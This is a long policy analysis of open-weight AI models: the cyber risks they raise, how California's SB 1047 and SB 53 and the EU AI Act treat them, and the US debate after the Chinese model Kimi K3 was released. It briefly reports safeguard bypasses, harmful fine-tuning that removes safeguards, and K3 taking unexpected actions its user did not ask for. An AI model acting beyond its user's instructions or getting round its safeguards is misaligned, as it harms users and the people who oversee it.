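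### Why this could destabilise relations between states

People who call open models "destabilising" usually mean more than a rise in crime. In November 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, addressed the subject in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026). The study examines the growing risk that the technology will spread among malicious non-state actors, such as criminal gangs and terrorist groups, and why policy has not kept up.

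*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out that sophisticated attacks used to be carried out by states and large companies, which had the necessary skill and time. Kimi K3's single complete run of The Last Ones suggests how that could change. The model did work by itself that would take an expert about 20 hours, though only against a small, weakly defended network that it had already been given access to. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading developers and government testing institutes now treat a major terrorist attack aided by AI, including a cyberattack, as a credible concern.

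If gangs become as capable as states, governments may also find it harder to work out who attacked them. UNIDIR (2026) reviewed the previous year's cyberthreats and found that the line between criminal and state-sponsored activity was already blurring. The skill behind an attack has been one clue to the attacker's identity, but it becomes less useful when anyone can download a model that supplies that skill. Investigators also can't get an account name or payment record from the developer of an open model. They would still have other evidence, such as the choice of targets and the movement of money, so attribution would be slower and less certain but still possible.

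Slow attribution is dangerous because governments feel pressure to respond quickly. If an attack shut down a country's hospitals during a dispute with its neighbour, ministers might have to respond within days, before they knew whether the attacker was the neighbour's army, a gang based there or someone elsewhere. Retaliating against the wrong party could start a conflict that neither government wanted. No one has shown that an open-weight model has caused such a crisis. But Booz Allen's account of attacks on several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026 attributes them only to "suspected" Chinese actors, which illustrates how uncertain attribution may be when a government has to decide.

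### What defenders can do before open models catch up

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before comparable models without safeguards are available to everyone. For example, after Mozilla gained access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

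Some people conclude that frontier developers must keep moving fast. Booz Allen, whose customers include the US military, wants the United States to "create and sustain cyber overmatch" by speeding up both defence and attack. The argument is strong if open models will keep improving anyway, because defenders would then lose their advantage within months if closed frontier developers stopped advancing.

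However, newer models help mainly with finding flaws and writing fixes, which other people then have to install. The programmer and blogger jyn thinks frontier models can find and fix the flaws in the time left, and that deploying the fixes is the hard part. In a hypothetical case, a closed model released in January can find a new kind of flaw, and an open model matches it in June. Software makers write the fixes by March, but some hospitals need until September to install them because they can't easily take their equipment offline. Those hospitals are exposed from June to September. A better closed model in April doesn't help them unless it speeds up installation, and it will probably find more flaws that they have to deal with.

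Publishing a fix can make things worse for users who are slow to install it, since it shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic tested this with Mythos Preview, which produced 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes and another 8 from 21 fixes for the core of Windows. Epoch AI then ran a similar test with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. For flaws like these, defenders may have only days before attackers have studied the fix, and the months by which open-weight models lag the frontier no longer help them.

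Others, including Sam Altman, conclude the opposite, that development may have to slow while society strengthens its defences. This argument also has a gap, because defenders can't use a model to find flaws until it exists. If the closed model in the example arrived in April instead of January, and the open one still followed five months later, the hospitals would be exposed for the same three months, but later in the year.

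A slowdown would help in a different way, by leaving more time between waves of flaws. If each new generation of models reveals flaws that take eight months to repair, and a new generation arrives every four months, the backlog keeps growing. With a new generation every eight months, defenders can finish one batch before the next arrives. They could also use the delay to replace old equipment and train staff, neither of which requires a new model. But they gain this time only if open-weight developers slow down too. That may happen if those developers depend on distilling the leaders' models, but it is much less likely if they can make the same advances themselves.

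Giving defenders early access to new models would directly lengthen their head start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in a staged release. Two weeks is long enough to fix some urgent flaws, but not long enough for the hospitals in the example. Developers can also try to keep dangerous skills out of their models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking data before publishing the model's weights. If UK AISI tested the published version, the model still matched Mythos 5 after the cut.

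The defence argument is therefore a weaker objection to pacing rules than it first appears. A rule that slows the training of new models can leave hospitals and software companies free to use every existing model, and many of them have not yet installed the fixes those models produced. The objection becomes much stronger if developers not covered by the rule keep improving their open models while developers of the leading closed models wait. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, warned in June that open models could soon gain hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos, and that this could make it harder for regulators and companies to respond to AI-powered attacks. A six-month pause in closed-model development could eliminate most or all of the defenders' lead.

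## How California and the European Union treated open models in frontier AI law

If a rule slows developers of closed models but not open ones, defenders lose their head start. Legislators could put the same duties on both, but a developer who has published a model's weights can't carry out every duty that the developer of a closed model can. If legislators exempt open models, a company might publish its weights to escape the rules. California faced this choice in 2024 and again in 2025, as did the European Union while writing its AI Act.

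### What SB 1047 required

California's Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. Other state AI laws mostly dealt with harmful outputs such as misinformation or discrimination, but SB 1047 would have regulated the development process, starting before training (Kohler 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*).

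The California Legislature passed the final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in late August 2024. It applied to any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Someone who fine-tuned such a model took on the same duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill was written with future models in mind. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, put the most advanced models of June 2024 at roughly a tenth of the threshold.

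The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It applied a form of marginal risk test by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's model had not caused or "materially enabled".

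The main duties came at three stages:

- Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety and security protocol.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
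- After release, it had to review its precautions every year, hire an outside auditor annually from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. The ban on unreasonably dangerous releases was the closest thing in the bill to a limit on the pace of development, because it prevented covered companies from getting ahead of rivals by skipping the work needed to make a model reasonably safe.

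### Why some duties did not fit open weights

The shutdown duty caused the most alarm. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development and includes Meta and IBM, objected to an early draft in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. It read the draft as requiring developers to be able to halt a model and everything derived from it, which they can't do once others have downloaded copies. No open model had yet been trained with 10^26 operations, so the group thought the bill would freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level.

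Legislators fixed most of this problem. The early draft tried to exempt some licensed copies, but the California Chamber of Commerce found the wording hard to interpret. In June the Assembly committee proposed that developers need only be able to shut down derivatives under their own control, and the final bill applied the same limit to the original model. A developer of an open model would therefore have had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled.

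Other duties still extended to copies on other people's computers. The developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model did not cause critical harm, and that investigators could trace any such harm to those derivatives. An open-weight developer would have to do this work before release, by testing what others could turn the model into. OpenAI ran tests like that for gpt-oss a year later, so such testing was feasible. But if a model did badly in the tests, the developer of a closed model could add monitoring, restrict access and perhaps release it anyway, while the developer of an open model might have to keep the weights private.

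The Assembly committee doubted that developers could be responsible for other people's fine-tuning. Under the bill, a model's original developer remained responsible for it until someone else fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the threshold computation. Yet OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, could start to change a model's behaviour. GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many, according to leaked figures that the committee cited.

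Read literally, the final definition of a derivative left out copies fine-tuned for $10 million or less, which would be nearly all fine-tuned copies. This was probably a drafting error, because developers still had to explain how their tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

### Who objected and what they won

In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta vice-president Rob Sherman told lawmakers that California's AI bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". Mozilla president Mark Surman worried about liability and compared the bill to telling people never to produce raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024).

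The best-known academic critic, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024), warned in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if someone might later delete it. She also noted that computer science students learn by studying open-weight models. Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* quotes the law professor Mark Lemley, who thought Google could afford compliance systems that start-ups could not. He added that developers of open models can't track the changes others make to them.

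Investors objected too. *Open Letter*, a petition for a veto, predicted that the bill would discourage AI investment and harm open-source development. After the veto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thanked the governor for siding with economic growth and "freedom to compute".

Some of the criticism was out of date. Li's article appeared in August, about seven weeks after the Assembly committee proposed limiting the shutdown duty. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the "kill switch" no longer applied to open models outside the developer's control. Lemley's point about tracking changes holds up better, since the bill kept the duty of care over derivatives.

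Wiener made further changes in August, which Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning was new, and no agency could lower it. People who fine-tuned an open model no longer had to count computation that others had already used to fine-tune it. Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, and Wiener dropped plans for a new regulatory division.

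These amendments protected people who build on open models more than the companies that publish them. The AI Alliance had asked lawmakers to limit duties to cases where the developer has control. The amendments did this for the shutdown requirement but not for the duty of care over derivatives. The group had also asked for separate open-source exceptions throughout the bill, which Wiener did not add.

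### How supporters answered

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, called the bill a bare minimum. Kohler quotes him as saying that open models bring benefits but also risk irreversible harm, and that terms of service forbidding illegal activity can't prevent it. Bengio (2024) also wrote in Fortune that the bill would encourage AI safety research. Anthropic, which the bill would have covered, gave it measured support after Wiener accepted some of the company's amendments. Anthropic expected serious misuse to become possible within perhaps one to three years.

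Many opponents of SB 1047 wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that this can't work against catastrophic misuse, because a developer who publishes weights can't enforce limits on how people use them. He also thought open-source advocates would regret use-based rules, because if California banned many uses and people openly broke those bans with downloaded models, legislators would probably turn against whoever had released the models.

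His first point is persuasive for the harms the bill covered. A law against making a biological weapon, for instance, does little to stop someone already prepared to commit mass murder, so the best chance to intervene is before the model's release. The point is less persuasive for ordinary fraud or harassment, where the police can often find the offender and the threat of punishment deters some people.

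### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The message does not mention open-source or open-weight models.

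Few of the bill's supporters believed these were Newsom's real reasons. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Scott Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said he would have welcomed these comments while there was still time to change the bill. Mowshowitz thought a broader bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed. He suspected that Newsom was worried about industry, had given in to lobbying, or was thinking of a presidential campaign.

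Newsom's remarks before the veto fit the first of these explanations. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) quotes him on California's position in AI: "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that he described the bill as the kind where the outcome depends on how persuasive the last caller was. Google and Facebook had spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of the year, on this bill and dozens of other matters.

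### How much the open-source objection mattered

Open-source campaigners took credit for the veto. The computer scientist Andrew Ng announced "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* and thanked the experts, engineers and activists who had fought the bill. Some evidence suggests that their argument reached Newsom. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to him that developers could not completely control what users do with their products, and Roll Call describes open-source software as one of the letter's main concerns. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he also named Li as one of three experts who would help the state write new safeguards.

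But Google and OpenAI, whose leading models were closed, also opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that national security was a matter for the federal government, and both companies warned that the bill could harm innovation and competitiveness. Their objections, and Newsom's fear of losing California's lead, would have remained even if Wiener had fully exempted open models. So the open-source argument was probably not enough to defeat the bill by itself.

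Mozilla and a professor speaking for her students made the opposition to SB 1047 look better, because politicians can't dismiss them as easily as they can dismiss Google complaining about a rule for Google. The campaign had a documented effect on the bill's wording, but its effect on the veto can only be inferred. SB 1047 therefore moderately supports the opposition route.

The critics opposed the bill mainly because they wanted to keep using open models or feared being held liable for them. Misuse was mostly raised by the bill's supporters. The members of Congress did cite it in one argument against the bill, saying that the bill concentrated on hypothetical extremes while ignoring demonstrable harms such as non-consensual deepfakes. In his veto message, Newsom likewise pointed to more than a dozen other AI bills he had just signed, which addressed "specific, known risks".

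This is better evidence for the attention route than the laws on abuse imagery, because here politicians cited visible harms to argue against a broad rule. But the legislature had passed bills on both deepfakes and catastrophic risk in the same session, so work on the first had not crowded out work on the second.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the text. The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the test based on the computation's cost. A developer above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Those with less revenue must publish only basic facts about each model. Both groups must report critical safety incidents within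 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

SB 53 drops the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, the annual audits, and the duty to put safeguards on derivatives. The duty to be able to shut a model down was removed in stages. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut a model down, but not to be able to do so. The enacted law does not require that disclosure either.

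SB 53 has no exemption for open models. Publishing weights counts as "deploying" a model, because it makes the model available for others to modify or copy. Open developers can still comply, since they write most of the required documents before release and have to report only the incidents they discover. California dealt with the duties that open developers couldn't meet largely by dropping them for everyone, including closed developers who could have met them. Open models were not the only reason for the cuts, because California also dropped an audit requirement that open developers could have met.

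The law does little to remove the advantage of cutting safety effort. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that it sets no particular standard for the published plans. A careless company could therefore write a weak plan and follow it, though the plan would be public. The legislature also conceded in the law's text that models from smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

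### The European exemption and where it ends

In November 2023, while negotiators were finishing the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the models that underlie AI products. Mistral, a French start-up known for its open-weight models, lobbied for lighter treatment. The negotiators kept binding rules but gave open models a partial exemption. In February 2024, Mistral launched its flagship model as a closed product and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament then asked whether the case for open source had been a cover for other interests.

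Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has given providers of general-purpose AI models four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two, and those based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there.

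To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information on its design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude models whose licences forbid commercial use or limit the number of users, and models that the provider charges for. Llama 2 would not qualify because its licence caps the number of users.

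The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities or number of users. Providers of these models must run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

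Open models lose the exemption at this point because publishing weights makes a model more transparent but does not make it safer. Outsiders can examine a published model, which partly makes up for missing paperwork but not for missing safety tests. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, adds that early notice is especially important for models that a developer plans to release openly, because it may be harder to make them comply after release.

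### Modified models and the Code of Practice

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This is close to the ratio in SB 1047 and has the same weakness. Someone who removes a model's safeguards using a thousandth of the original computation takes on none of a provider's duties. The original developer must still assess the risk before release, but it cannot control the modified copy.

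The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter includes monitoring a model after release. A closed developer can do this partly from its own records. For developers without such records, the Code's suggested methods include channels for reporting problems, rewards for finding flaws, and searches of public forums and software sites for signs of misuse. These methods can reveal a dangerous modified copy that someone posts publicly, but they will usually miss one that a criminal keeps private.

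The Code also tells providers to choose safeguards that suit how they release a model and can withstand attacks such as harmful fine-tuning. One example it lists is withholding the weights at first. A developer of open models that takes this guidance seriously would have to test altered versions of its models, as OpenAI did.

Signatories need not apply the Code's protections against theft to a model that is less capable than a model whose weights are already public. This makes sense for a single company, since thieves gain little by stealing a model worse than one they could download for free. But it also means that a developer who never signed the Code can reduce the security required of signatories by publishing the weights of a more capable model.

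### Enforcement and Chinese developers

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, including Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act that would mainly delay its rules for high-risk uses of AI. The amendments would not change the open-source exemption or the 10^25 threshold.

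The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so Chinese developers have the same duties as American ones. The Commission's leverage depends on how much business the company has in Europe. Alibaba sells cloud services there, so a fine would matter to it. A Chinese start-up that gives its weights away and has no European offices might ignore a fine. Even if it wanted to obey an order to withdraw its model, it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. The Commission's first list of companies that had signed the Code, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral but no Chinese developer. Meta had refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

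A developer can also try to avoid the EU's law by excluding the EU in its licence, as Tencent, another Chinese company, has done with some of its Hunyuan models. If the exclusion is clear and a European company puts the model into a product anyway, the Commission's guidelines make that company responsible as the provider. This rule puts pressure on honest businesses but has little effect on anyone who downloads the weights to commit a crime.

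### Whether exempting open models creates a way round the rules

The table compares the three texts.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main safety duties | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 10^25 operations, or designation |
| Exemption for open models | none | none | some paperwork, only below the threshold |
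| Limit on dangerous releases | developer may not release | none | Commission can order restriction or withdrawal |
| Modifier becomes responsible at | 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | 10^26 operations of its own | a third of the original computation |

A frontier developer can't escape the main duties in any of these texts by publishing its weights. In the EU, publishing them would spare it from preparing two sets of documents if its model were below the threshold, but it would still have to prepare both if the model were above. Qiu and colleagues model a developer that opens its weights when the penalty for staying closed exceeds the cost of opening. Here the penalty is some paperwork, which might sway a company with a weak model that earns little, but not one with a model worth billions.

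The thresholds leave a much larger gap. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The same calculation for Kimi K2 gives about 3 × 10^24. OpenAI treated both R1 and Kimi K2 as serious rivals to gpt-oss, yet neither would have automatically triggered the main safety duties, even if it had been closed.

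Whatever his motives, Newsom had a better argument against thresholds based on size than the bill's supporters allowed. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and distillation lets a follower use even less. A fixed threshold can cover the first developer to reach a dangerous level of ability and miss one that reaches it a year later with a tenth of the computation. The European exemption makes this gap slightly worse, because the documentation it waives for smaller open models includes a record of the computation used, which would help the Commission decide which models to examine more closely.

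There is still a good case for exempting some open models. A university that gives a model away earns nothing from it and may not be able to afford a lawyer or an auditor. If compliance costs the same for everyone, it burdens small developers most and leaves only large companies building models. Researchers would lose models whose inner workings they can study, and the public would not learn of flaws those researchers might have found.

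But whether a developer publishes its weights is a poor guide to whether it needs lighter duties. Meta and Alibaba could afford any of the duties described here. SB 53 uses revenue instead, which protects a university and does not reward a rich company for publishing weights. However, a start-up with billions from investors and few sales would face only the lighter duties, even if it had trained one of the most capable models. Because the release of weights is irreversible, it is also a reason for more testing beforehand, whatever the developer's size.

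None of these rules would have slowed development much, so the gap below the thresholds has put frontier developers at little disadvantage so far. A rule that held back for six months any company training models with more than 10^26 operations would put those companies at a real disadvantage, because followers below the threshold could keep working and publish their models. Legislators could lower the threshold, but the rule would then cover more universities and small firms. They could also base the threshold on a model's test performance, as the EU's power of designation partly allows. The rule would then cover a follower that built a capable model with less compute, provided that someone tested the model before its developer published the weights.

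## Kimi K3 and the American debate over banning Chinese open-weight models

A rule based on test results works only if a government can make the developer wait for the results before releasing the model. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model, shortly before its developer planned to publish the weights. Neither government had the power to stop the release. Within days of the model's launch, officials in Washington were discussing how to keep Americans from using it, and much of the American technology industry was organising to prevent such restrictions.

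### What Moonshot released

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released K3 through its app and API on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. According to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026), K3 was the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and anyone could copy, change and redistribute it.

In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI concedes that the model trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The table shows a few of the company's published results, along with those of GLM-5.2, the leading Chinese open model the month before.

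| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (DeepSWE) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
| Programming (FrontierSWE) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 67.3 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 82.7 |
| Office and professional work (GDPval-AA v2) | 1,668 | 1,760 | 1,748 | 1,514 |
| Hard academic questions (HLE, no tools) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | not given |

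Moonshot ran many of its tests itself and used different supporting software for different models. In some tests, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered whenever Fable 5 refused, which may have lowered Fable's scores. Outside Moonshot's own tests, K3 took first place on a public leaderboard for designing web pages, ahead of Fable 5, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety over eroding* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

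K3's low price alarmed American companies as much as its scores did. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes K3 as approaching American performance "at a fraction of the cost". Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, but only $0.30 per million for input its servers had recently processed. Moonshot says such input typically makes up 90% of the total in programming, which would bring the average input price down to $0.57 per million tokens.

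Kimi K3's weights are free, but the hardware needed to run them is expensive. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together. Stored at four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. Just holding them in memory would take about 18 chips with 80 GB each, while gpt-oss-120b can run on one such chip. Most people who want to use K3 therefore have to go through a company that runs it for them.

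UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 was still well behind the best closed models at hacking, but that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated network. The American models in the same tests also attempted such work, but only because the testers had switched off some safeguards that are on in the public versions. The testers covered only cyber risks and could run only some of their usual tests, so their results don't show how K3 would respond to someone asking about a biological weapon. Moonshot also warns of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make decisions its user did not expect when instructions are unclear. This could cause harm even if the user means none.

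### The allegations about chips and distillation

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building K3 with American technology it had no right to use. According to *White House* (Stan, 2026), Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used more of these chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. He also accused the company of distilling Fable 5.

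Outsiders can verify little from a social media post, and Moonshot had not disclosed which chips it used for training when it published the weights. The charge about Fable 5 is plausible, since Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of distilling its models, as PBS reported. But Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 from all customers between 12 June and 1 July, so Moonshot would have had to collect the model's answers before 12 June or in the two weeks before K3's launch, unless it used answers that others had saved. Moonshot attributes its progress to better engineering, which it says made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2.

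Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, thought the United States should embrace Chinese AI, not ban it. This was a disagreement about the remedy, and someone could believe all of Kratsios's allegations and still agree with Huang. (Huang left the company in November, as Nvidia announced.)

Whether the allegations are true matters for the race. Cutting off Moonshot's access to American chips and the outputs of American models would slow it down much more if it needed both to build K3 than if it could have built K3 without them.

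### How one order shut down two closed models

A month before K3 appeared, the US government showed how quickly it can act against a closed model. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time.

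Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government seemed to have learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the finding minor because other public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass. It argued that suspending models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases if applied across the industry. Anthropic still complied, and the models remained unavailable to the public until 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

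The order may have been a mistake, but it worked because one company held the weights, ran the models on servers it controlled, and was subject to American law.

If the government had tried the same with K3 in August, it could have ordered Moonshot to withdraw the model, but a company in Beijing had little reason to obey. Even if Moonshot had closed its app and API, anyone with a downloaded copy could have kept using it. The government could also have ordered American websites to delete the weights, but it would still have had to track down every existing copy, including those abroad.

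The reach problem has two causes. The developer is in another country, and its model exists in many copies. Both apply to K3 and to most of the best open-weight models. If K3 had been closed, only the first would have applied, and American officials could have tried to block connections to Moonshot's servers. With an American open-weight model, only the second applies. The government can't recall the model, but it can stop the company from publishing the next one.

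The June order may also have made the problem worse. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter from US senators warning that a "black-box U.S. Government process" could make American models seem at risk of sudden shutdown. Businesses that fear losing access overnight have a reason to download a model, and the best downloadable models are mostly Chinese. Fortune cites early signs that Chinese officials were debating whether to keep the country's most advanced models from foreign users. Businesses can keep using weights they already have, but they can't count on getting the next version.

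### Whom each proposal would reach

American officials had considered restricting Chinese open models before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four plans from 2025. Officials who worried about stifling innovation had blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and K3 revived the effort.

One plan was to put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies may not supply with American technology without a licence. The government had come close to doing this just before K3. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Listing Moonshot would restrict American businesses that supply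 it with chips, software or services. Axios' source expected a listing to cut off American access to the models as well. However, the list formally restricts supplying a company, not downloading from it, so many American users would probably give up K3 more out of caution than legal necessity. Users in other countries would have even less reason to stop using it.

Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were also "on the table". Sanctions would deter American customers from paying for Moonshot's API and American investors from buying its shares. They would do less to limit use of the published weights, since people who run those pay Moonshot nothing.

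A second plan from 2025 was for the National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office to issue a public warning. A warning can't compel anyone, but banks, hospitals and defence contractors would probably follow it, because ignoring it and then suffering a breach would be embarrassing. A start-up short of money might take the risk, and criminals have no reason to care whether the government thinks a model is secure.

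A third plan would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Since no one can guarantee that a large language model is secure, cautious hosts would treat this as a ban. This would affect many more people than the hosts, because most Americans who use a model as large as K3 rely on a host to run it. The plan would not apply to hosts in Singapore or Shenzhen.

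Under the fourth plan, which the Commerce Department circulated as draft rules, the department would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models. Depending on the wording, the rules could have covered almost any American business, including those that run the models on their own machines. They would have been difficult to enforce, since companies can keep such models on private servers, as Tom's Hardware points out.

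Members of Congress preferred to restrict what the government buys. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's draft defence bill would do the same for the Department of Defense, naming ten companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The section would also cover models substantially derived from those companies' models, for instance through fine-tuning or distillation. Both proposals would affect companies that want government contracts, but not the rest of the private market. The rule on derived models would close an obvious loophole but would be hard to apply, because a supplier may not know whose outputs its model was trained on.

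All of these measures would mainly affect law-abiding Americans. That makes sense if the worry is that a Chinese model might contain a hidden weakness, or that American industry might come to depend on it. A government has good reason not to let a model it can't trust write software for its weapons. But these measures wouldn't do much about an extortion gang in another country, and only the Entity List and sanctions would make it any harder for Moonshot to train its next model.

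### Hosting, chips and large buyers

People who think the reach problem is exaggerated reply that a government does not have to control every copy. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an International Center for Law & Economics essay on Truth on the Market, argues that companies that provide access to models are often in the best position to prevent misuse. The argument fits K3 well because the model is so large. A company that offers K3 through its own API has much the same control over its customers as OpenAI does over those using a closed model.

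A gang could get around this by renting the chips and running K3 itself, because a company that rents out whole machines usually doesn't see what its customers do with them. It could also use a host in another country. Running K3 doesn't require American chips either. Feng reports that Alibaba and Huawei had already adapted their systems to run it by the time the weights came out. Controlling hosting is therefore useful for the largest models and casual misusers, but it does little about smaller models that run on a home computer.

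Control over chips matters most for the race, because a developer needs many of them to train its next model. Moonshot seems to have been short of chips. The Global Times reported that the company suspended new subscriptions about two days after K3's launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

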